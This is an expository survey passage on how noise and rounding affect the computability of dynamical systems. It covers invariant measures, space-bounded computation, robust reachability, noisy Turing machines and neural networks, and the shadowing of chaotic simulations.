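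With Gaussian noise, the exceptional noise levels disappear and the map can be less regular. *Efficient computation of stationary measures and the Lyapunov Landscape* (2025) treats maps on the interval from −1 to 1 that may have jumps, as long as they send no set of positive length into a set of length zero. For every positive noise level, such a system has exactly one stationary measure, which has an analytic density. The paper proves that this measure is computable and gives a numerical method with rigorous error bounds.

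### Skipping ahead with matrix powers

A simulation has to run until its starting state no longer affects the statistics, and the theorems guarantee only that this happens eventually. Under Gaussian noise with ε = 0.1 on an interval of length 1, the probability density of a jump from one end to the other is about 10⁻²¹. The general proof relies on such jumps because it must also cover maps that do not help to mix the states. The resulting bound on the mixing time is of order exp(1/ε²), or about 3 × 10⁴³ steps for ε = 0.1. (A 2015 letter on this work mistakenly gives the exponent a minus sign, and exp(−1/ε²) would be less than one step.) Many systems settle far sooner, but some do take astronomically long.

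The algorithm repeatedly squares the table of one-step probabilities instead of simulating these steps. The first squaring gives the probabilities for two steps, the second gives them for four, and 145 squarings cover more than 3 × 10⁴³ steps. A program can therefore compute a system's statistics long before the system would reach them.

Repeated squaring takes a lot of memory when the power is so large. In *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2015) found a method that needs much less. Its principle is already visible in a system with two states that switches with probability 0.1 at each step. Its table is

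M = (0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues of M, the factors by which it stretches certain special vectors, are 1 and 0.8. After a billion steps these become 1 and 0.8 to the power of a billion, which is practically 0. The polynomial p(x) = 5x − 4 produces the same two values, since p(1) = 1 and p(0.8) = 0. So instead of multiplying M by itself a billion times, we can compute 5M − 4I, where I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The diagonal entries are 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 and the others are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so each state has probability 1/2.

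The required power of an n × n matrix can be written as a polynomial in that matrix of degree less than n. The method first changes the matrix very slightly, if necessary, so that all its eigenvalues are different. It then uses logarithms to compute the required power of each eigenvalue, finds the polynomial that maps each eigenvalue to its power, and applies that polynomial to the matrix.

This gives a bound on memory when f is smooth, has suitably bounded derivatives, and can be computed by a program that uses very little memory. Computing the invariant measure to accuracy δ then takes memory at most polynomial in log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ). Using so little memory lengthens the running time, which can grow somewhat faster than any polynomial in the number of digits.

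### How much a noisy system can remember

The term log(1/ε) in this bound is roughly the amount of information that the noisy system can carry. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015), in *Space-Bounded Church-Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems*, define the memory of a system as the largest possible mutual information between its present state and its next state, over all distributions of the present state. Mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about one quantity from knowing the other.

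The mutual information between the present state X and the next state Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next state and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the present one. On an interval of length 1, H(Y) is at most 0, its value for the uniform distribution. (For continuous quantities, entropy can be negative.) The remaining uncertainty comes only from the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε, it is about log₂(4.13ε), so the memory is at most about log₂(1/ε) − 2 bits.

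For ε = 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is about 10, so the memory is about 8 bits. Uniform noise gives a similar figure of about 9 bits, because an interval of length 1 fits 500 separate noise ranges of width 0.002, and picking out one of 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits. These figures are upper limits, and a map that sends every state to the same point has no memory. In the three-state example, the exact rule can pass on 1 bit, because states 2 and 3 have the same successor, and the noise reduces this to about 0.76 bits.

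### The finest useful map of a chaotic system

Physicists have approached the same limit by asking how finely it makes sense to divide a noisy system's states. Without noise, one can divide the states of a chaotic map as finely as one likes, using longer cycles to mark smaller regions. For noisy maps, Lippolis and Cvitanović (2009), in *How well can one resolve the state space of a chaotic map?*, propose adding longer cycles only until the neighbourhoods of adjacent cycle points overlap. The width of each neighbourhood depends on the noise and on how strongly the map stretches distances there.

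For a fixed point where the map stretches distances by a factor Λ, the neighbourhood extends to either side by

σ = √(Δ/(Λ² − 1)),

where Δ is the variance of the noise. Their main example is f(x) = 8x(1 − x)(1 − 0.6x) with Δ = 0.002, which is a standard deviation of about 0.045. At the fixed point x = 0, the map stretches distances eightfold, so σ is about 0.0056. One step turns a distance of 0.0056 into 0.045, and the noise then hides it. Because stretching differs from place to place, so does the attainable resolution, whereas earlier work had mostly used a single average for the whole system.

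In this example the rule gives seven regions, while the memory formula gives about 2.4 bits for noise of this size, or five or six distinguishable states. Trajectories of this map eventually leave the interval from 0 to 1, and the seven regions are enough to predict how fast. About 52% of the remaining trajectories leave at each step, compared with 50% without noise. Cvitanović and Lippolis (2012), in *Knowing when to stop*, found that this rate agreed to three significant digits with the result from a table of 128 equal intervals. Over a range of noise levels, the two methods agreed to within 2%.

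Cvitanović and Lippolis call their rule a hypothesis and test it on maps of a single variable. Because the rule uses a sharp criterion for overlap, a small change in the noise can abruptly change the number of regions.

### The space-bounded Church–Turing thesis

According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical device can complete in finite time. In their letter, Braverman and colleagues propose a space-bounded Church–Turing thesis, under which a physical system with s bits of memory can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory polynomial in s, even if the system runs forever. This version is attractive partly because a system's memory is usually much easier to estimate than its computational power. It should also hold for quantum systems. Quantum computers can probably solve some problems much faster than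 ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer can simulate them with only a quadratic increase in memory.

A stronger statement, which they call the Simulation Assertion, concerns predicting the system rather than computing with it. It states that a program can find the long-run statistics of such a system to n bits of precision using memory polynomial in s + log n. This is a theorem for bounded systems of fixed dimension under Gaussian noise, given the above conditions on f, but a conjecture for physical systems in general. In their companion paper, Braverman and colleagues concede that artificial constructions easily refute the general version. For example, the noise itself could be very hard to compute. A continuous-time system could also fit increasing amounts of computation into ever shorter intervals, although quantum mechanics probably sets a minimum time for each operation.

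The letter also restates Theorem A more broadly, for every noise level and for infinite-dimensional compact spaces. But the proof in the 2012 paper covers only finite-dimensional spaces and excludes the countably many exceptional values of ε.

### Why the memory bound is nearly the best possible

Braverman and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can use much less memory. They showed how to encode any Turing machine with a finite tape in a noisy map of an interval. If the machine has S possible configurations, they divide the interval into 2S² small pieces. Each piece in the left half represents one configuration and a clock reading from 0 to S − 1, and the map sends it to the centre of the piece for the next configuration and clock reading.

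If the machine accepts its input, the state passes through all the pieces of the right half and then returns to the beginning of the computation. If the machine rejects or the clock runs out, the state returns to the beginning immediately. The noise is so small compared with a piece that it rarely causes a wrong step, and each restart clears any errors. The right half therefore has a long-run probability of more than 1/3 if the machine accepts and almost 0 if it does not, so anyone who can compute the invariant measure can determine whether the machine accepts.

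A machine with ten bits of memory has 1,024 configurations, so the map has about 2 million pieces, each less than a two-millionth of the interval wide, and the noise must be much smaller than the width of a piece. This first version of the map jumps between pieces, but a smooth version works as well if the noise is smaller still. In general, the memory needed to compute the invariant measure grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε), while the algorithm described above uses an amount of memory at most polynomial in log(1/ε).

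For a single variable with ε = 0.001, the problem is small, because 8 bits can distinguish only 256 states. It becomes hard when the noise is extremely weak or there are many variables. With independent noise of this size in each of a thousand variables, the limit on memory is about 8,000 bits. No known algorithm can solve every problem of that size in a reasonable time, although every such problem is decidable.

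### Systems with unlimited memory

In the 2012 paper, Braverman and colleagues conjectured that noise always removes noncomputable behaviour from finite-dimensional systems. The three theorems support this for invariant measures, but the conjecture also covers other long-run properties and remains unproved in general.

The conjecture treats an ordinary computer that can keep adding storage as infinite-dimensional. Such a computer corrects small errors as it runs, so it could carry out any computation despite noise. A bounded state space also matters. The letter mentions a smooth system with a fixed number of variables that can robustly simulate any Turing machine, but its variables can grow without limit, so it has infinitely many distinguishable states.

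Undecidability can also return when a question covers systems of every size, as happens on infinite lattices. *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026) shows that no algorithm can determine from the noise rate how the lifetime of stored information grows with system size. The paper contrasts questions about all sizes with the work of Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, who studied one fixed system at a time.

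## Noisy Turing machines and reachability under small errors

The theorems about random noise concern long-run frequencies. An engineer who checks an aircraft's control system needs to know instead whether the system can ever enter a dangerous state, even if every small error turns out as badly as possible. For exact systems, such reachability questions are undecidable, because the halting problem is one of them. Yet the programs that engineers use for these checks often finish. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) recounts the folk conjecture that grew out of this observation, which is that undecidability arises only in systems that are sensitive to infinitely fine detail, and that real systems do not have this sensitivity. Whether the conjecture holds depends on what counts as a small error.

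### Errors far from the head

In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) measure the size of an error on a Turing machine's tape by its distance from the head. In the n-perturbed version of a machine, any symbol more than n cells from the head may change into any other symbol before each step, while symbols within n cells are not perturbed. In Moore's encoding, such changes move the point by less than 10⁻ⁿ, so a large n means a small error. The changes are worst-case errors, so the n-perturbed machine accepts an input if at least one sequence of changes leads it to the accepting state.

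A machine that moves right along an empty tape and accepts only if it finds the symbol # runs forever when there are no errors. In its 5-perturbed version, a # can appear six cells ahead of the head, and the machine soon reaches it and accepts. The same can happen for n = 5 million, only later. In contrast, a machine that halts after visiting 100 cells behaves the same way in its 100-perturbed version, because the errors never change a cell that it visits.

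A machine accepts an input under vanishing errors if its n-perturbed version accepts the input for every n. The machine is robust if it accepts the same inputs under vanishing errors as it does without errors.

Similarly, for a map f, a target is reachable under vanishing errors if, for every positive ε, worst-case errors of size ε can lead an orbit to it. A small region is a better target than a single point, because an orbit that halves its distance to 1/4 at every step never reaches 1/4 exactly, but can reach it with any positive error.

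### Why robust systems are decidable

We can confirm that an exact machine accepts by running it, but we cannot always confirm that it never will. Under vanishing errors, we can confirm that a machine never accepts, but we cannot always confirm that it does.

The behavior of the n-perturbed machine depends only on its internal state and the 2n + 1 symbols within n cells of the head. When the head moves right, the leftmost of these symbols drops out and a new one enters on the right, which can be any symbol because its cell was exposed to errors. The machine is therefore equivalent to a finite graph, with one point for each combination of internal state and nearby symbols, and arrows for the possible steps. A machine with three internal states and three symbols has 81 such points for n = 1 and about 31 billion for n = 10. A program can follow the arrows from the starting point and determine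 whether any path leads to acceptance.

The program does this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it finds an n for which no path leads to acceptance, the machine does not accept under vanishing errors. Otherwise the search never ends. Acceptance under vanishing errors is therefore co-enumerable, which means that a program can confirm every case where the machine does not accept, but may not be able to confirm every case where it does.

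Acceptance by a robust machine is decidable. For such a machine, the answers with and without vanishing errors are the same, so we can run the exact machine and the search through windows side by side. The first ends if the machine accepts, and the second ends if it doesn't.

The same proof works for maps on a bounded region. The program covers the region with small balls and draws an arrow from one ball to another if an exact step plus an error might lead from the first to the second. These arrows are like the dotted arrows in the search for ergodic measures, but here the program uses them to rule out a path. Blanc and Bournez proved the result for every computable map that stretches distances by at most some factor L, and showed that balls of radius less than ε/(2L + 2) are small enough. For ε = 0.01 and L = 4, a radius below 0.001 is enough. If such a map is robust, a program can also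 draw the set of all pairs of a starting point and a point reachable from it, to any resolution.

Martin Fränzle had found a similar result in 1999 for hybrid automata, which combine continuous variables with switches between a finite number of modes, as a thermostat does. The undecidability proofs for these automata store a whole number n as 2⁻ⁿ, which fits unlimited memory into a bounded region. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza, 2012) restates Fränzle's theorem. It applies when the variables are bounded and the errors can be as large as ε. A program can then compute a number i such that the disturbed automaton can reach, within i switches, everything the exact automaton can ever reach.

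### No general test for robustness

No algorithm can determine in general whether a system is robust. Asarin and Bouajjani built an example that shows why, although they used it to prove something else. They took a map of the plane that simulates a Turing machine and added a third coordinate, the height. The motion starts at height 2, and the exact map leaves the height unchanged. The target can be reached only from height 1 or below, and if the simulated machine halts, the motion ends at once.

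Errors of size ε can lower the point by almost ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, the point can reach height 1 in about 1,000 steps unless the machine halts first. If the machine halts after a million steps, errors smaller than a millionth cannot lower the point to height 1 in time, and sufficiently small errors do not disturb the simulation either. The target is therefore reachable under arbitrarily small errors exactly when the machine runs forever.

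In the exact system, the target is never reachable from this starting point. Vanishing errors change this answer exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that could always determine whether such an answer is robust would solve the halting problem. The example also shows that small errors alone do not make reachability decidable, but only change which answers a program can confirm.

One can run the two procedures side by side without knowing whether the system is robust. If either ends, its answer is correct for the exact system. Both run forever only when the exact system never reaches the target but arbitrarily small errors could take it there.

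Some realistic models are not robust. Casagrande and colleagues studied a model of two neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory. If both are exactly at rest, they stay at rest, but from every other start they approach the same repeating cycle. Arbitrarily small errors can take the system from rest to the cycle, so the model is not robust. The paper extends this result to all hybrid automata of a common type that have continuous trajectories, a single possible future from each state, and at least two different long-run behaviours. The exact behaviour of the two neurons is easy to describe, so the lack of robustness is unrelated to universality. It affects only starting points on the border between two outcomes, and Casagrande and colleagues regard such a sharp border as unrealistic.

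### Why memory corresponds to precision

Once a system is robust, one can ask how small the errors have to be. Blanc and Bournez answered this exactly for Turing machines. They showed that a problem is in PSPACE if and only if some machine solves it and gives the same answers when n-perturbed, where n grows polynomially with the length of the input.

One half of the proof is simple, because errors beyond the part of the tape a machine uses cannot affect it. For the other half, a program must search a diagram with exponentially many windows using little memory. To find out whether a path of at most 2^t steps leads from window A to window B, the program tries every window as a midpoint and checks each half of the path in the same way, reusing the same memory. For the diagram with 31 billion windows, naming a midpoint takes 35 bits and the search needs 35 rounds of halving, so the midpoints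 take up about 1,200 bits. An ordinary search that marks every visited window would be much faster but would need 31 billion bits.

For maps on a bounded box, n is the number of reliable binary digits. Suppose f is computable in polynomial time and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. If errors of size 2⁻ⁿ don't change the answers, with n polynomial in the length of the question, then reachability is in PSPACE. Each extra digit doubles the number of balls needed along each coordinate, but adds only one bit per coordinate to the name of a ball.

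Such a problem is PSPACE-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Blanc and Bournez had proved PSPACE-completeness for piecewise linear maps like Moore's. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, extended the result to smooth maps and continuous-time systems. The construction writes the tape in base 4, using the digits 1 and 3 for the two symbols and 0 for the blank. This leaves gaps between the codes, so two different configurations of a machine with S cells are at least 4^−(S+1) apart. If all four digits were used, there would be no such gap, because 0.0333… and 0.1 are the same number in base 4.

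The precision that this requires can be counted in bits per cell of tape:

| Reason for needing precision | Bits per cell |
|---|---|
| Keeping the codes of different configurations apart | 2 |
| Moves of the head can magnify an early error fourfold per cell | 2 |
| The machine may run for exponentially many steps, each with a new error | up to 5 |

A machine with 100 cells therefore needs errors below 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, up to a constant factor. The proof does not minimize the number of bits of precision required, but that number grows in proportion to the memory.

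Blanc and Bournez write that space, meaning memory, corresponds to precision. A system confined to a bounded region must keep more digits reliable to use more memory. The memory of a randomly noisy system follows the same pattern, growing like log(1/ε). Robustness removes undecidability because no fixed number of digits is enough for an endless tape, but PSPACE problems remain difficult.

Blanc and Bournez found a similar correspondence for time. Here the tape stays intact, but after n steps the machine's internal state may change arbitrarily. A problem is solvable in polynomial time exactly when some machine still solves it despite such changes, for some n that grows polynomially with the length of the input.

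### True, or false by a margin

Logicians have a related way to avoid undecidability. Statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable, but if the sine function is also allowed, even simple statements that a number with some property exists become undecidable. Under δ-decidability, which Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke introduced in 2012, an algorithm must answer "yes" if a statement is true and "no" if it is false by more than δ. If the statement is false by δ or less, either answer is allowed. For example, the statement that some x between 0 and 10 has a sine of at least 1.01 is false by 0.01, so for δ = 0.001 the algorithm must answer "no". If we replace 1.01 with 1.0001, the statement is false by only 0.0001, so the algorithm may give either answer.

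Blanc and Bournez show that a system is robust exactly when every statement that one point is reachable from another is either true, or false by some margin. A statement is false by a margin ε if some region contains the start but not the target, and no step with an error below ε can leave that region. In the map with two attracting points from the previous section, the interval from 0 to 3/8 is such a region for errors smaller than 1/16. In δ-decidability, the user chooses δ in advance, whereas in a robust system each question can have its own margin, which may be extremely small.

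Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, seeks an algorithm that determines whether a point ever leaves a given closed set when the map is known only approximately. The algorithm reads increasingly accurate approximations of the map, the set and the starting point, and encloses the successive points of the orbit in small regions. If one of these regions lies entirely outside the set, the point escapes. If the union of the regions lies inside the set and the map sends this union into itself, the point never leaves. Otherwise, the algorithm uses better approximations and follows the orbit for longer.

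Neumann proved that this algorithm halts whenever the answer stays the same under all sufficiently small changes to the problem, and that no correct algorithm halts in any other case. The cases where it halts are also dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any case. Density alone does not guarantee that the algorithm halts in most cases, since the fractions are dense among the real numbers but have total length zero.

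The algorithm can fail on very simple problems if the set is unbounded. Under f(x) = 2x, the orbit of 1 never leaves the set of non-negative numbers, but the algorithm runs forever because it can check the map only on bounded regions. Another map could agree with f on any such region and then send the orbit below zero. For linear maps, Neumann avoids this problem by first compressing the infinite space into a bounded one.

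### Errors that leave universality intact

All the positive results for maps on a bounded region let errors enter at every step and accumulate. Asarin and Bouajjani contrast their theorem with one by Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin, who found that reachability in hybrid systems can remain undecidable despite small errors. Henzinger and Raskin keep the rules of the automaton exact and perturb the trajectory, replacing a single trajectory with a thin tube of neighbouring ones. A trajectory in the tube may be slightly displaced at every moment, but the displacements do not accumulate, so they need not erase the fine detail that encodes a computation.

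The proof of decidability also requires a bounded region, because a finite number of balls of a given size cannot cover an infinite space. Daniel Graça and his co-authors constructed smooth systems that simulate any Turing machine despite a fixed level of error, by letting the variables grow without limit. These systems store the tape as a whole number instead of a fraction, so different tapes are at least 1 apart, however long they are. If each step begins by approximately rounding to the nearest whole number, errors of up to about a quarter do not affect the simulation. Reachability in such a system is undecidable even though the system tolerates small errors. However, a tape of 50 decimal digits now requires a variable as large as 10⁵⁰, where the earlier encoding required a precision of about 10⁻⁵⁰. A physical device with bounded voltages or positions cannot represent such large values.

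In *Noisy Turing Machines*, Asarin and Collins replace worst-case errors with random ones. At each step, every symbol on the tape changes with probability ε, independently of the others. For any fixed positive ε, a program can compute the probability that the machine accepts, to any accuracy. Noise can always change the symbol under the head, so the machine keeps getting new chances to halt. (Entering a state from which it can never halt counts as rejection.) A program can therefore list runs of increasing length and stop once the probability of a longer run is negligible.

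As ε goes to zero, however, the limit of these probabilities can solve the halting problem. The machine simulates a given program on three copies of a tape and corrects errors by majority vote. On a fourth, blank tape, a head moves right until it meets a symbol written by noise. Over t steps, there are roughly t² opportunities for noise to write a symbol in the head's path, so the head travels for about 1/√ε steps, which is around 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million for ε = 10⁻¹². If the program uses at most 1,000 cells, the chance that noise corrupts the same cell on two of the three copies during 1,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶ is below 1%.

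The machine accepts if the program halts before the fourth head stops, and rejects otherwise. The noise level ε controls how long the program has to halt, and this time grows without bound as ε goes to zero. If the program halts after a million steps, the machine will probably reject it at ε = 10⁻⁶, but will accept it with probability close to 1 once ε is small enough. If the program never halts, the probability of acceptance goes to zero as ε does.

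The probability of acceptance need not converge as ε shrinks, and can swing between values near 0 and 1. If acceptance means that the probability keeps returning close to 1, these machines can decide exactly the problems in the class Π₂. One such problem is whether a program prints infinitely many outputs, which is harder than the halting problem. This gives a real machine no extra power, because its noise level is fixed and the probabilities at that level are computable. But the limit of computable noisy systems can be noncomputable, and someone who extrapolates from several noise levels to zero has no general way to know when the levels are low enough.

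### Neural networks with noisy states

A recurrent neural network feeds its outputs back into itself, so its present state can depend on everything it has read. With exact real numbers as states, such networks can simulate Turing machines. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that common types of random noise limit them to recognising regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The result applies to networks that have bounded states and answer correctly with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by a fixed amount. Noise blurs the distribution of states, so only finitely many distributions are possible, apart from small differences. If two input strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the network gives the same answer for both when the same symbols follow them, so it can sort strings into only finitely many classes.

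A year later, Maass and Eduardo Sontag showed that Gaussian noise, which can move the state anywhere in one step, is even more restrictive. The network can recognise a language only if some fixed number of final symbols determines whether a string belongs to it. If each step reduces the influence of earlier states by at least 10%, as in the three-state example, the acceptance probabilities of two strings with the same last five symbols differ by at most 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A network that must accept strings in the language with probability at least 0.8 and all others with probability at most 0.2 needs a difference of at least 0.6, so it can recognise the language only if both strings belong to it or neither does.

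Such a network cannot recognise the strings that begin with a 1, although this takes only one bit of memory. Weak bounded noise can leave such a bit intact forever, as in the map with two attracting points. Gaussian noise of any strength eventually pushes the state across the barrier, but if the noise is weak enough, this can take far longer than the network needs to read any input it will ever receive.

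## Rounding errors and the trustworthiness of computer simulations of chaos

The theorems about random noise don't cover rounding, which is deterministic. Since rounding leaves only finitely many states, every simulated orbit ends in a cycle, and all questions about the simulation's long-run behaviour are decidable. But the answers may be wrong for the exact system, and the cycle may be too long to find.

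### A map small enough to draw

The Gauss map sends x to the fractional part of 1/x. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) simulates it in an 8-bit format that has 49 numbers from 0 to 1. If we draw an arrow from each number to the one the simulation computes next, every path through the diagram ends in a cycle. Every simulation has such a diagram, but most are far too large to draw. A program can still check, one by one, all 1,065,353,217 numbers from 0 to 1 in single precision, a common 32-bit format.

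A program can find the cycle in a simulated path without storing the whole path. It runs two copies of the simulation, one twice as fast as the other, until both are in the same state. This takes little memory, but the running time still depends on the length of the cycle and of the path leading to it.

### How the doubling map collapses to zero

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, doubles a number and drops the whole part, which shifts its binary digits just as the multiply-by-ten rule shifts decimal digits. Almost every true orbit spreads evenly between 0 and 1, but on a computer the digits run out, as they did for the rounded value of 1/7. A fraction with 53 binary digits, the precision of the 64-bit double-precision format, reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps and stays there.

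Floating-point formats also include tiny numbers whose first nonzero digit is far to the right of the point, and these take longer to reach 0. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed every single-precision number from 0 to 1 and found that all had reached 0 after 149 steps.

The arithmetic in these steps is exact, and only the starting value is rounded. Extra digits delay the collapse but do not prevent it. For example, the true map has a cycle that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, but no finite binary format can represent either number exactly. Shujun Li's *When Chaos Meets Computers* (2004) had already shown that the tent map, which doubles numbers up to 1/2 and doubles the distance to 1 for larger numbers, also loses its true long-run behaviour at every floating-point precision.

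Rounding errors can even make a simulation more accurate. Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023), in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, ran the doubling map in a 16-bit format that stores numbers as logarithms, which makes subtracting 1 inexact. The errors kept supplying new digits, so the orbits did not collapse. They measured accuracy by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance from the correct, uniform distribution was 0.05 in this format and 0.5 in the formats where every orbit ended at 0.

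### How long the cycles are

Most maps do produce rounding errors at every step. Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, describes a simple model for their cycles. It treats each new point as a random choice among N possible states until some state comes up twice. The probability of no repetition among the first n points is about

exp(−n²/2N),

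which falls to one half when n is about 1.18√N. The same formula explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

Single precision has 2²³ evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 2, and double precision has 2⁵². The square roots of these counts are about 2,900 and 67 million. Lanford tested the model on x → 2x + 0.5x(1 − x) mod 1. With 2²³ points, nearly all starting values ended in cycles of 4,898 or 1,746 steps. In double precision, 517 of 1,000 random starting values ended in a cycle of 27,627,856 steps and 320 in one of 88,201,822. A modern processor can complete either cycle in about a second.

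The square-root rule gives only the order of magnitude of the cycle lengths. With 16,777,216 points, nearly every starting point led to the same cycle of 5,300 steps. With one point fewer, there were ten cycles, and the longest had 3,469 steps.

A cycle can still have the right statistics. Lanford's histogram of the 27-million-step cycle was almost indistinguishable from the exact invariant density. The results were much worse for the map x → 1 − 2x², which is the logistic map with a = 4 in other coordinates. In double precision, orbits from 890 of 1,000 starting points ended at an unstable fixed point that almost no true orbit reaches. In logistic coordinates, this point is 0. If an orbit comes within about 4 × 10⁻⁹ of 1/2, the next value is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and 1 maps to 0.

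Adding variables makes the cycles much longer, because the number of possible states grows exponentially. Klöwer and colleagues used 16-bit numbers to simulate the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with an adjustable number of variables. The longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables, 294,995 with five and about 33 billion with nine. For a climate model with a million variables, they extrapolate a cycle length of more than 10¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the simulation is periodic in principle, but no computer could run it long enough to repeat.

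### True orbits close to computed ones

Rounding errors matter long before the computed orbit starts to cycle. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987) point out in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* that if errors double at every step, an orbit computed with 50 binary digits loses all relation to the true orbit from the same starting point after about 50 steps. Yet numerical studies often ran for hundreds of thousands of steps. The usual defence is that the computed orbit may be close to a true orbit with a slightly different starting point.

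A sequence of points y₀, y₁, y₂, … is a δ-pseudo-orbit of a map f if each yₖ₊₁ is within δ of f(yₖ). A computed orbit is a pseudo-orbit whose δ is the largest rounding error in a step. A true orbit ε-shadows it if the two are within ε of each other at every step.

Suppose a program repeatedly multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole part, but adds an error of 0.0009 each time. The true orbit from the same start differs from the computed one by 0.0009 after one step, 0.0099 after two and 0.0999 after three. But if 0 and 1 count as the same point, a true orbit that starts 0.0001 higher stays exactly 0.0001 above the computed one. Each multiplication increases the gap to 0.001, and the error reduces it to 0.0001 again. If the errors vary but never exceed δ in size, one can find the start of such a true orbit, called a shadow, by working backwards from the later errors. Each step backwards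 divides their effect by ten, so the shadow is never more than δ/9 from the computed orbit.

Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved a general version for invertible maps, the shadowing lemma, which *Shadowing Lemma and Chaotic Orbit Determination* (2015) reviews. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every δ-pseudo-orbit near a hyperbolic set stays within ε of a true orbit at all times. A set is hyperbolic if the directions at each of its points split into those the map stretches and those it shrinks, by factors bounded away from 1. Earlier errors fade in the shrinking directions, and adjusting the starting point corrects for later errors in the stretching directions.

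### Why shadows break off

The systems that people usually simulate are not uniformly hyperbolic. The logistic map, for example, has slope 0 at x = 1/2, so it shrinks small distances near that point. Hammel and colleagues nevertheless proved that for this map, with a = 3.8 and starting at x = 0.4, a true orbit stays within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one for 10 million steps.

They also conjectured that with errors of size δ, one can expect a shadow within √δ for about 1/√δ steps. The map's flatness near 1/2 suggests why, since a shift of d there changes the next value by only 3.8d². Correcting an error of δ therefore requires a shift of about √δ/2. An orbit comes that close to 1/2 roughly once every 1/√δ steps. If an error then pushes the computed value above 0.95, the map's maximum, no true orbit can match it, and the mismatch grows.

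Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, found a similar obstacle for tent maps. These maps have the shadowing property for almost every slope between √2 and 2, but there are exceptions arbitrarily close to any slope in that range. Even for the exceptions, the computed orbit stays close to a true orbit of a tent map with the same or a slightly larger slope.

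In higher dimensions, the number of stretching directions may change along an orbit. If a direction shrinks for a long time and then begins to stretch, neither kind of correction works. To cancel the later errors, the shadow would need a small displacement when the stretching begins. Because distances had been shrinking until then, that displacement would have to have been enormous earlier.

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a map stretches distances in a direction, and it is negative if distances shrink. In *Obstructions to shadowing when a Lyapunov exponent fluctuates about zero*, Dawson, Grebogi and colleagues (1994) traced failures of shadowing to exponents that fluctuate about zero when measured over limited times. A computed orbit may then have no true orbit near it. They expected such failures to be common in simulations with many variables. *Robust route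 to unshadowability in physical systems* argues that they should be common in coupled systems, because the chaotic attractors of these systems can contain cycles with different numbers of unstable directions.

In the Lorenz 96 system, the number of unstable directions can change along a chaotic trajectory. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023) followed such a trajectory and repeatedly identified the unstable cycle that stayed closest to it. In one transition between cycles, the number of unstable directions fell from five to four. Near such transitions, the closest cycle matched the trajectory slightly less well than average. For systems of this kind, *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems* concludes that even a deterministic model should be expected to give only statistical predictions, such as averages and fluctuations.

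### Shadows with the wrong statistics

Where shadowing holds, if a quantity varies smoothly with the state, its average along a computed orbit must be close to its average along the true orbit that shadows it. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) therefore regards such averages as reliable in principle, and reports that many simulations without guaranteed shadowing also appear statistically reliable. But Lanford objects that the shadowing lemma does not guarantee that the shadow is a typical orbit. In the doubling map, for example, the orbit that stays at 0 is a true orbit and therefore its own shadow, but its statistics differ from those of a typical orbit.

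The exact doubling map stretches each half of the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole interval. Suppose a slightly inaccurate program splits the interval at 0.51 instead of 0.5 and stretches each part over the whole interval. Typical orbits of the inaccurate map spend 51% of their time in the left part. Each stays within 0.02 of a true orbit of the doubling map, but 51% of the binary digits of that true orbit's starting point are 0s, compared with 50% for almost every number. The true orbit that shadows a typical computed orbit is therefore untypical, although the resulting error in the statistics is small in this case.

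Chandramoorthy and Wang proved in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (2020) that shadows can be untypical with probability 1. Untypical orbits can be hard to recognise because they need not be periodic. In the tent map, for example, if each binary digit of the starting point repeats the previous one with probability 0.7, the orbit looks chaotic but spends 70% of its time in the left half of the interval instead of 50%.

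How much this matters depends on the quantity being averaged. Chandramoorthy and Wang compared three unstable cycles of the Lorenz equations, a chaotic model with three variables, with a typical orbit. The third variable averaged between 23.05 and 23.37 on the cycles and 23.67 on the typical orbit. Another quantity, negligible unless the third variable is close to zero, averaged about 10⁻⁵ on the typical orbit but less than 10⁻²¹ on all three cycles.

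### Errors in the generalised Bernoulli map

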